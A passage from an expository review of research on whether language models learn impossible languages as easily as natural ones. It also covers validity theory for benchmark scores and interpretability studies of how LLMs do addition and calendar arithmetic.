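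The results within the Reverse family fit poorly with the idea that more impossible languages are harder to learn. PartialReverse was slightly easier to learn than FullReverse, although a language that changes direction mid-sentence seems stranger. Kallini and colleagues acknowledge that FullReverse may look syntactically plausible.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a later experiment with GPT-2 small, found a large gap between natural language and reversed text. The final loss, the quantity that training reduces, was 0.83 for natural language and 1.81 for the reversed version. With only one training run per language, nobody can tell how much of that difference would remain if the experiment were repeated.

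### Surprisal at the verb marker

Because overall perplexity could hardly detect the Hop rules, Kallini and colleagues measured surprisal at the markers themselves. Their first test averaged the surprisal of the marker in its correct place. In the second, they compared the marker with the word that would come next if someone had left the marker out. For the NoHop sentence in the table, the comparison is

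surprisal("his" | "He clean") − surprisal(S | "He clean")

Suppose a model gives the marker a probability of 1/2 and "his" a probability of 1/64. The surprisals are 1 bit and 6 bits, so the difference is 5 bits. A large positive difference means that the model gives a high probability to a marker at this point and a low probability to a sentence without one.

The NoHop models did best on both tests throughout training. The TokenHop and WordHop models also learned to predict the marker in the right place, but less well. TokenHop tended to be easier than WordHop, probably because models process text as tokens, and a word may be one token or several. People don't process language in these tokens, so Kallini and colleagues caution against taking this difference as a sign that models learn like humans.

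The marker tests are the strongest evidence in the study against "equal facility". The three languages have the same sentences and markers, carrying the same information, and differ only in the marker's position. Hunter has argued, however, that the experiment doesn't show whether the difficulty came from counting or from the marker's distance from its verb.

### The route inside the network

Kallini and colleagues then used interventions to find out how the Hop models choose between the singular and plural markers. They ran a model on the opening of a sentence with a singular subject, then on the same opening with a plural subject. They copied the plural run's internal state, at one layer and one token position, into the singular run. If the model then gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one, the copied state carried information about number. They repeated this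 at every layer and position to trace where that information travelled.

In all three kinds of Hop model, the swap worked at the subject's position up to about the third of the network's twelve layers, and at the last token before the marker in later layers. The NoHop models reached almost 100% success after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the other two kinds.

On this evidence, the models trained on the unnatural rules had no special mechanism for tracking grammatical number and learned the same solution as the control models, only more slowly. The intervention compares the two markers at a point where a marker is due, so it shows how the model remembers whether the subject was singular or plural. It doesn't show how the model works out that four words have passed, which is the strangest part of the rule.

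Kallini and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise noun phrases, verb phrases and other phrase types from the models' internal states. They found no clear differences among the standard Reverse and Hop models. They suggest that the Hop rules may have been too mild to disturb how the models represent the rest of the sentence.

### Soft preferences instead of hard limits

Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the GPT-2 study, argue that transformers share some inductive biases with people, but they don't claim that transformers contain a universal grammar. They think the biases of neural networks are mostly soft. A network can represent a huge variety of languages, including impossible ones, but training reaches some of them much more easily than others. In Chomsky's tradition, by contrast, a learner's biases are mostly hard, meaning that they rule out whole classes of grammar.

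One proposed bias is towards information locality, which many of the harder languages in the GPT-2 experiments disrupt. Another is towards low sensitivity. A rule is highly sensitive if a small change to the input usually changes the output. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, because changing any single digit reverses the answer.

A transformer can represent parity, but only with finely balanced weights. A slight change to them produces a less sensitive rule. Training adjusts weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to reach such weights. Sensitive rules also seem to be rare in human languages. Futrell and Mahowald know of no language in which a word is well formed only if it contains an odd number of some particular sound. Repeated negation works like parity, but a sentence with six "nots" in a row is rare and hard to follow.

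If they are right, a network without any built-in grammar can still favour some of the patterns that human languages favour. That would weaken the argument that only a specialised language faculty could produce these preferences, but it would not show that people lack such a faculty, because two learners can share a preference for different reasons. Futrell and Mahowald accept that people may have innate biases specific to language. They also concede that models need far more text than a child does, though they see no evidence that built-in linguistic structure is the main thing missing.

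### A research programme in four phases

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) explain how experiments with impossible languages could contribute to a theory of human language. Linguists have few other ways to study which languages are possible. The languages that exist owe much to accidents such as migration, and adults who learn an artificial language in a laboratory are influenced by the language they already speak.

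Their programme has four phases. First, researchers collect possible and impossible languages. Any language that people speak counts as possible, and the most useful impossible ones lie close to the boundary. Second, researchers train models on matched pairs from the two groups. Third, they identify the models' biases and use them to form hypotheses about human biases. Fourth, they change the models' design, training text or objective to separate the two groups better, then test the new models on the language pairs again.

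The third phase depends on linking hypotheses, and Kallini and Potts regard finding informative ones as the real challenge. Their example is that many current models have, in effect, perfect memory over long stretches of text, and people do not. If restricting a model's memory gave it more trouble with impossible languages, this would support a hypothesis that links the model's memory to human memory, and both to the structure of human languages.

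Kallini and Potts hope that linguists might eventually use such models as evidence about languages whose status is unclear. This could be circular, because researchers who have adjusted a model until it rejects the languages on their list can't then cite its rejections as support for the list. They would need to show that the model also correctly classifies languages that weren't used to adjust it.

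The programme also has no set threshold at which a model counts as having learned a language. Kallini and Potts prefer to treat learning as a matter of degree, for people as well as models. This suits experiments that compare learning speeds, but it is hard to reconcile with Chomsky's picture, in which a child's innate grammar either allows a language or does not.

### The case that the results support Chomsky

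Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that the GPT-2 models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, including the partly reversed language from their own earlier study. A child with a universal grammar should find such a language far harder than English, but the models' perplexity was only slightly higher.

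They also argue that the languages with large gaps are poor tests. In the random shuffle, word order has no structure to learn. DeterministicShuffle has structure but uses a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, so a model has to learn many random languages at once. Any learner would find that harder than one language, whether or not it had a bias towards human grammar.

Bowers and Mitchell support this with the "no free lunch" theorems, a set of mathematical results about learning and optimisation. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than any other, so a method that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another. Every language model must therefore do badly on some languages, so showing that one does adds no information. They consider success on impossible languages the informative result, because it contradicts the claim that the model learns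 as people do.

Their final argument is that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do, as one would expect if the models had no universal grammar. Universal grammar is supposed to explain why children learn so quickly, by reducing the number of grammars they have to consider.

Bowers and Mitchell wrote that Kallini and colleagues had reported two impossible languages that were harder than English. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to critics, correctly points out that every altered language was harder. This correction does not settle the objection, because several of the differences in overall perplexity were small. The test on verb markers, which Bowers and Mitchell do not discuss, is a stronger answer. The models learned WordHop's rule less well than the control rule, even though WordHop is neither random nor a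 mixture of many languages.

The no-free-lunch argument also proves less than Bowers and Mitchell suggest. The theorems guarantee that something will be hard for a network to learn, but not what. A network could have learned the displaced marker faster than the adjacent one, and the experiment showed that it didn't. The objection about complexity is harder to answer, because a general preference for simple patterns might produce most of the ranking without any special fit to human language.

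*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) defends Chomsky's position along similar lines, attributing any remaining differences in how easily networks learn to the computational complexity of the altered languages. But if complexity makes some impossible languages harder for a network, the network does not learn all languages with "equal facility". This leaves only the narrower claim that networks have no preference for human languages over impossible ones of the same complexity.

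### What would count against each side

Kallini and colleagues said that if GPT-2 had learned their impossible languages as well as natural ones, the result would have gone against them and supported Chomsky's claim, at least for that type of network. They also invited defenders of the claim to name other impossible languages if they found these uninformative.

Any reliable gap between possible and impossible languages is evidence against Chomsky's original claim, and GPT-2 small showed such a gap in the marker tests. Testing the narrower claim requires a different experiment, using pairs of languages that are equally complex and differ only in whether people could acquire them. If models consistently did better on the possible language in each pair, Chomsky's defenders would find it hard to explain why. Existing studies in other languages have had mixed results.

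Bowers and Mitchell hold language models to a much stricter standard. They reject a network as a model of human learning if it succeeds on some impossible languages, so only one that struggled with all of them could pass. It would presumably also have to learn real languages from about as much text as a child encounters. They note that McCoy and Griffiths recently tried to give language models a built-in bias of this kind, but that the models did not then need much less data.

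Futrell and Mahowald hold that a model can be informative about human languages without failing on impossible ones, so success on PartialReverse doesn't count against them. Their position would be hard to defend if networks regularly learned languages that violate locality, or that depend on highly sensitive rules, as fast as comparable languages that do neither. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) found that fine-tuned models with billions of parameters perform similarly on possible and impossible languages. This is weaker evidence against their position, because a soft bias can slow learning without limiting what a large model eventually learns.

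Kallini and Potts consider matches and mismatches with human learning equally valuable, so no single experiment could refute their research programme. The fair test is whether its linking hypotheses predict new results.

### The human side of the comparison

All these arguments assume that people find impossible languages hard, but the evidence for this is thin. Raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical, so researchers have studied adults learning a second language. Mitchell and Bowers describe two such experiments. In one, from 1993, Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language, Epun, to a man with an exceptional gift for languages and to a group of ordinary adults. Neither he nor the others mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence.

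Ten years later, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese that combined real grammar with invented rules. One invented rule always placed the word for "not" after the third word of the sentence. These volunteers did master the unnatural rules, although they responded faster to the natural ones. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that people may fail the test that critics set for language models.

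Brain scans from the same experiment support a different reading. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, increased as the volunteers learned the natural rules, but better performance on the unnatural rules went with less activity there. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible languages from impossible ones. The volunteers may have solved the unnatural rules as puzzles, using general reasoning. If so, they used two different mechanisms, which their accuracy alone would not have shown.

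## The case that a score alone does not identify a mechanism

Sceptics argue that a language model's accuracy may not reveal how it reaches its answers, and the same may have been true of Musso's volunteers. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation and so can't show which is true.

### Four ways to add two numbers

Suppose a model answers every sum of two two-digit numbers correctly. It could be using any of four procedures:

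- A table stores the answer for each of the 8,100 ordered pairs.
- Decimal carrying adds the numbers column by column and carries at ten.
- Flexible carrying works in the same way but carries at whatever base the prompt specifies.
- Conversion rewrites both numbers in base 10, adds them there and rewrites the total in the original base.

To add 35 + 47 in base 9, a model could convert the numbers to base 10 (32 and 43), add them to get 75, and convert 75 back to base 9 to get 83. It could also add the base-9 digits directly, carrying at nine instead of ten, which gives 83 without producing 75.

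| Procedure | 35 + 47 in base 10 | 235 + 147 in base 10 | 35 + 47 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 82 | no answer | 82 (wrong) |
| Decimal carrying | 82 | 382 | 82 (wrong) |
| Flexible carrying | 82 | 382 | 83 |
| Conversion | 82 | 382 | 83 |

A model that relies on a table of memorized sums will fail on longer sums, and a change of base will also make a model that can only carry in decimal fail. But a model that adapts its carrying to the base and a model that converts the numbers to decimal, adds them and converts the result back would both get full marks in base 9, as well as in every other base and at every length, so their scores can't distinguish the two methods.

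Probability theory shows why more sums would not help. Let F stand for flexible carrying, C for conversion and s for the score. Bayes' rule gives

P(F | s) / P(C | s) = [P(s | F) / P(s | C)] × [P(F) / P(C)]

The left side is how many times more probable F is than C after the test, and the last ratio is how many times more probable it was before the test. If both procedures always give the right answer, a perfect score is equally probable under each, so the middle ratio is 1 and the test doesn't change how probable F is relative to C.

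Adjusting the carry to the base and converting to decimal and back are both general procedures, so a researcher who only wants to know whether the model has a general procedure doesn't need to know which one it uses. But passing a finite test doesn't establish even this weaker claim. A model could pass the two-digit tests in both base 9 and decimal by storing a table of sums for each, and the base-9 table would need only 5,184 entries.

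Imperfect scores are even harder to interpret. GPT-4 could have scored 23.4% in base 9 by applying a general procedure with frequent errors, or by carrying correctly on about a quarter of the prompts and using decimal carrying on the rest.

Errors contain information that the total score omits. Suppose a model sometimes forgets to carry. If it adds directly in base 9, it could fail on 35 + 47, which requires a carry, but not on 26 + 31, which doesn't. If it converts to decimal, adds, and converts back, it could fail on 26 + 31, which becomes 24 + 28, but not on 35 + 47, which becomes 32 + 43. The wrong answers would also differ. Forgetting the carry in base 9 leaves the last digit right, whereas forgetting it in 24 + 28 gives 42, or 46 in base 9, so both digits of the correct answer, 57, come out wrong. These errors would distinguish two procedures that perfect scores cannot, but only if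 the model's mistakes are in carrying.

### More abstract claims need more evidence

Specialists in psychological and educational testing have studied such inferences for decades under the name of validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply one version of it to machine learning, the argument-based account, which they take mainly from Michael Kane's work on educational tests. On this account, validity is a property of the conclusion that someone draws from the scores, not of the test itself, and it comes in degrees.

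Researchers who follow the account first state the conclusion they want to draw and list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores. They then collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They often have to repeat these steps several times. Kane compares the conditions to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument can fail if one of them fails.

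Freiesleben and Zezulka try the method on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to track progress in image recognition. When another group rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how often a model will recognise images in general, but much better evidence of which models are better.

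The same method applies to addition. Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of two-digit base-9 sums right. Researchers could draw any of the conclusions in the table below, and each one requires the conditions in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Conclusion | Added conditions |
|---|---|
| It gets about 90% of all such sums right | The test sums are a large random sample and were not in the training data |
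| It adds well in base 9 | Accuracy holds up with longer numbers and other wordings |
| It can add | The sums cover what people mean by addition, including other bases |
| It has a general addition procedure | Researchers know how such a procedure and its rivals would behave, and the results count against the rivals |
| It uses flexible carrying | Some evidence separates this procedure from others that give the same answers |

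The first row is easy to establish. With 1,000 random sums and a score of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. Adding more sums of the same kind reduces that error but does not help establish the lower rows. Many claims about models would have to be limited to the rows near the top. GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy in base 16 fell sharply between two digits and four, so its two-digit score does not support even the second row's conclusion for that base.

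Freiesleben and Zezulka's standards still allow conclusions about mechanisms, because they don't demand certainty. Their conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so a weaker set may be enough, and the ImageNet case shows that a narrower conclusion can still be useful.

### Defining a procedure by its predictions

The fourth row of the table requires a theory of what a general addition procedure would do, and the argument-based account gives little help in building one. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends an older approach for this purpose. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed defining a psychological property by its predicted relations to other properties and to measurable results. They called the web of these relations a nomological network.

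Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example. A well-established theory of human abilities links reasoning to tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. It predicts that people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers would build tests for all three abilities and check whether the scores of many models are related as the theory predicts. Convergent analysis looks for the expected correlations, and discriminant analysis checks that scores for supposedly unrelated abilities are unrelated.

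A small network for "this model has a general addition procedure" might contain these predictions:

- Models that add well in base 9 also subtract well and count well in base 9.
- A model's accuracy on a sum does not depend on how often that sum appears in ordinary text.
- Longer numbers lower accuracy by about as much in base 9 as in base 10.
- Skill at adding in base 9 is unrelated to knowledge of, say, geography.

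The network could even help distinguish between two procedures that can both produce perfect scores on base-9 addition: converting the numbers to another base and carrying flexibly. If models convert, those that are poor at rewriting numbers from one base to another should also be poor at base-9 addition, a link that flexible carrying doesn't predict.

Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any two skills will be correlated across models, including base-9 addition and geography. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the "capabilities" extracted by the standard psychological method often reflected model size. Kearns's own statistical model treats size as a separate influence on capabilities, which removes the dominant factor. A correlation between adding and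 converting would mean little without a similar correction for size.

A failed prediction is also ambiguous. If models that add well in base 9 subtract badly, the subtraction test may be faulty, or the theory linking the two skills may be wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the test first, because machine-learning benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but always blaming the test could protect a mistaken theory.

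Even if all of a network's predictions succeed, they do not establish a mechanism. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, which no set of correlations can show. Freiesleben accepts that correlations don't meet this standard, but he considers the standard too demanding for something like reasoning in language models, because nobody has found such a thing inside one. He notes that research on models' internal workings has mostly explained narrower operations, such as addition.

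### Clocks inside networks

That research began with networks far simpler than a chatbot. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 plus 6 is 2 if they wrap at 12. They proposed that the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds by rotation. On a circle of 12, the number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. They add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2.

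A network can't rotate anything directly, but it could get the same result from an identity in trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here x and y are the angles of the two numbers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named this method the Clock and found that a different method, which they called the Pizza, better describes some small transformers. So even a one-layer network trained on a single task can reach the right answers in more than one way.

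Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in models trained on general text. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. Inside each model, the state for a number *a* was close to a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix because it combines a straight line with circles.

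To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced its internal state for that number with the helix version of the original. If the helix contains what the model needs, the answer to the original sum should become more probable. Copying in the real state raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 units, and the helix version raised it by 7.21. A nine-term polynomial managed only 3.09. (Each figure comes from the layer where the method worked best.)

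In their account, GPT-J first copies information about both numbers to the last position in the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices into one for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. For 35 + 47, the circle with period 10 gives a last digit of 2, while the straight line and the circle with period 100 give the approximate size. None of these steps carries a digit between columns, so GPT-J's method is not among the four procedures in the worked example. A researcher who tested those four and ruled out three would have wrongly concluded that GPT-J uses the fourth.

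Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step of their account, in which the model combines the two helices, and only suppose that this step uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the total also had less causal influence in Llama than in the other models. The researchers accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

### A clock or a bag of heuristics?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and reached an apparently conflicting conclusion. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more probable, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

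They found these rules in individual neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. For the subtraction 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule picks out 158, but many of them support it at once, which makes it the most probable answer.

About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums to which that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell by less on other sums. The sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of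 rules. However, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the sums it got wrong.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds to even totals both follows a simple rule and carries the information in a circle with period 2. But Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as only part of the mechanism. They also chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, so another team might have sorted the neurons differently.

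Both studies used only numbers that the models' tokenizers encode as single tokens, so their results don't cover numbers that span several tokens or models that tokenize each digit separately. Neither study tested a base other than 10. If the internal circles have periods suited to base 10, a model would need another step to answer in base 9, and a mechanism that is reliable for ordinary sums could still be narrow.

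Asking a model how it adds does not reliably reveal the mechanism it uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the total, and another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation is itself an output, which the model could have learned from the many texts in which people explain addition that way.

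### Adding months in base 10

The best evidence that tests of a model's internals can distinguish procedures that score equally comes from calendar questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model could reach the correct answer, February, either by rotating halfway round a circle of 12 months or by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into a month.

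Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had rotated around the calendar, the copied state should contain February but not 14. The model usually answered the addition problem with 14, sometimes with 114, and never with a month. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The copied states also distinguished a total of 9 from a total of 21, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of 12.

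Copying in the other direction also worked, with the state from "6 + 8 =" making the model answer a month question with February. On this evidence, Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10 and then converts the total, much like the conversion procedure for base 9. Days of the week and hours gave similar results.

The internal evidence also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama answered only 82% of the month questions correctly when the gap was a year or less, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. When the internal state from questions it got wrong was copied into an addition problem, the model produced the correct total 63% of the time. For the month twenty months after October, that total is 30. This suggests that the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, which the wrong answer alone could not have shown.

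In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, do much of this addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The same neurons handle months, weekdays and hours, as one would expect of a fairly general procedure. Yet the model could not do modular arithmetic when Feucht and colleagues explicitly posed problems modulo 7, 12 or 24. It can evidently combine addition and conversion in calendar problems, but not when the same problem is written in mathematical notation.

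### Hundreds of models with the same score

The arithmetic studies explain behaviour that researchers had already seen. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a model's internals can also show what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training strings perfectly. The first accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The second also requires proper nesting, so that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

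All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. Li and colleagues also tested them on strings such as ")()(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't properly nested. Sixty-six models accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 checked only whether the string began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers. The experiment shows underdetermination in actual networks, since models with almost identical scores on familiar strings followed at least three different rules on the unfamiliar ones.

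Li and colleagues next looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models as they processed familiar strings. They examined attention heads, the components that determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. Some heads distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened from other positions. Among the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But about a third of all the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

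A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. On models held out at random, predictions from the attention heads scored 0.85, while predictions based only on how the models had been built and trained, such as their number of layers, scored 0.95. The heads predicted better than these settings when the held-out models had a combination of settings that was missing from the comparison group, scoring 0.73 against 0.54. Developers are in much the same position when they change the design of a new model.

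A second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. The training examples, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the one in the main clause. The rules produce different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". How much a model attended to the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which rule it would follow, with a score of 0.76. The models differed almost only in their random starting weights and order of training data, so their training settings could not have predicted which rule each would follow.

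Li and colleagues found that an attention head can predict which rule a model follows without carrying out that rule. They made every head in the parentheses models draw equally on all earlier tokens, which removed the heads' attention patterns. Models with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected if those heads helped carry it out. Models with another type followed it more often, so those heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule that their presence predicted. In the question models, removing the pattern made almost no difference.

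Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

A reliable sign of how a model will behave under new conditions is useful whether or not it is a cause, but it is not enough to support a claim about mechanism. Li and colleagues say explicitly that their aim is prediction, and they compare their approach to genetics studies that link inherited traits without tracing how the genes work.

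### Weak points of internal evidence

The validity theorists' argument also applies to looking inside a model. An intervention is a measurement too, and its result implies something about the mechanism only when combined with further assumptions.

Researchers may find information in a model's internal states that the model does not use for the task. Llama's internal states do represent the months as a circle, and earlier work had made that circle a natural candidate for the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues found it at the position of the month's name in the question. They found no such circle for the answer at the position and layer where the model combines the two inputs. One appeared at that position only several layers later. Anyone who inferred the mechanism from the month's circle would have chosen the wrong procedure.

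Interventions test more directly whether a network uses a representation, but they can put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. To change Llama's answers by resetting its number circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size. They take this as a hint that the circles alone may not control the later steps. The stray answer of 114 instead of 14 may also be a side effect of copying a state into a different context. Possibly the model never needs to represent hundreds when it adds months, so the copied state doesn't specify them. Kallini and colleagues ran less of this risk with GPT-2 because they swapped states between nearly identical sentences.

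Li and colleagues compare the problem to gene editing, where the editing tool can trigger a cell's defences against tumours and distort the experiment's result. Networks may also have backup components that take over when one is switched off. If so, seeing no effect after switching off a component is weak evidence that it plays no part.

Findings from small networks don't always carry over to large ones. Work on small networks trained to do modular addition suggested that a language model would add months by rotating around a circle of 12. Llama does use circles, but it follows a different procedure, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model closely and warn against assuming that others work in the same way.

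The quality of research on model internals is a further concern. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 pieces of this research by reading the reports and examining and running the code. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem. In one, the results were described as "strongly" supporting the conclusion, although the proposed mechanism had retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

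That figure doesn't mean that nine in ten published findings are wrong, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 pieces and many of the failures were ordinary software problems, such as missing packages. Bai and colleagues also used an AI system for the checks and counted an item as failed if any of three runs failed it. The system did agree with human experts more than 80% of the time, though, and the human-written projects had serious gaps too. One lacked the code for two of its reported experiments, so nobody could repeat them from the published files.

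## What makes an impossible language hard for a model?

GPT-2 was worse at learning to place a verb marker four words after the verb than directly after it. Kallini and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models do not learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, replies that the comparison changed two things at once. To place the marker four words after the verb, a model has to count and to link two items that aren't adjacent. Placing it directly after the verb requires neither, so the result can't show which of the two made learning harder.

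### Counting and constituents

Linguists' claim about counting concerns words that belong together but are separated in a sentence. Hunter illustrates it with English questions. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A rule that moved the third word to the front would also work here. But in "The dog in the corner will bark", the third word is "in", so the rule would produce "In the dog the corner will bark?"

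Looking for the word "will" doesn't work either, because a sentence can contain it twice. The second "will" moves in "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", but the first moves in "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark". The rule that covers all these sentences refers to constituents, which are groups of words that act as a unit. In the first example, "The dog that will chase the cat" is one constituent, the subject. The word that moves is the auxiliary verb of the main clause, whatever its position.

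Rules that link separated words by constituents are found throughout human languages, but no known language links them by counting. The proposed human preference is therefore for constituent-based rules over counting rules. Hunter accepts that a person might learn a counting rule in a simple experiment, perhaps by using other mental abilities, and that a model might learn one too. The test is whether the learner finds the counting rule harder than a comparable rule based on constituents.

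The altered language with the displaced marker has one more rule than the one with the adjacent marker, because the adjacent marker is not a comparable rule. Both languages keep English question formation and verb agreement. Agreement does depend on constituents, since the verb in "The gifts from the man win" agrees with "gifts" and not with the nearer noun "man", but the two languages share that rule. A learner might need longer for an extra rule of any kind.

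### A fairer comparison

Hunter suggests comparing the counting language with a new language in which the marker (S for a singular verb) follows the verb's object. The table shows his example sentences and the distance from verb to marker in the new language. In the counting language, that distance is always four words.

| Marker after the object | Words between verb and marker | Marker after four words |
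|---|---|---|
| He clean his very messy bookshelf S | 4 | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |
| He clean the bookshelf S with glee | 2 | He clean the bookshelf with glee S |
| He clean it S with a big red broom | 1 | He clean it with a big S red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is messy S | 5 | He clean the bookshelf that is S messy |

Both languages separate the marker from the verb, but only one requires counting. If GPT-2 learned the object rule more easily, it would show the preference that linguists attribute to people. If it learned both equally well, distance would more likely explain the original difficulty. Researchers would have to match the average distance across the two languages, because objects are often single words such as "it". They would also have to decide what counts as an object in phrases like "look up the number", and leave out sentences without an object.

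His other suggestion keeps the adjacent marker but compares it with a marker placed four words after the subject. "He always clean S his messy bookshelf" would compete with "He always clean his messy S bookshelf". This comparison is easier to build but less informative, because the adjacent marker always follows a verb, which makes it easier to predict, and is still closer to the verb than its competitor.

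The later experiments on impossible languages described below include neither comparison. Most test other alterations, and the one that does displace a verb marker again compares it with an adjacent one. But they show which other changes make a language harder, and whether the English results hold in other languages.

### Beyond English

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 12 languages from four families. They used the same sentences in every language, from sources such as film subtitles, TED talks and the Bible. The English version had about 10 million words. They altered each language in nine ways (eight shuffles and a full reversal) and trained three models per version. On English, their ranking of the shuffles matched the original study's exactly.

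In 11 of the 12 languages, the natural version had lower average perplexity than every altered version at every point measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity than the natural version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gaps narrowed as training went on, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

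Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, using 90 million tokens of Wikipedia for each, and altered each language in six ways. They used two shuffles and two kinds of reversal, swapped the first and third tokens of every sentence, and placed a marker three tokens after each verb. For each of the 54 pairs of original and altered languages, they averaged the difference in perplexity over all of training.

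The natural version did better in 28 of the 54 pairs, about what chance would give. It beat the version with neighbouring tokens swapped in eight of nine languages, but it beat full reversal and the swap of the first and third tokens in only two of nine each. In most pairs the two learning curves were nearly the same.

Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, tested languages that are unusual but not impossible. Languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, overwhelmingly have prepositions ("in the house"), while those that put the verb last, such as Japanese, tend to have postpositions ("the house in"). Linguists call languages that follow such patterns harmonic. Xu and colleagues broke five of these patterns, one at a time, in English and Japanese, whose word order is close to a mirror image of English.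 A simple preference for putting heads, such as verbs and prepositions, first or last would have produced opposite effects in the two languages.

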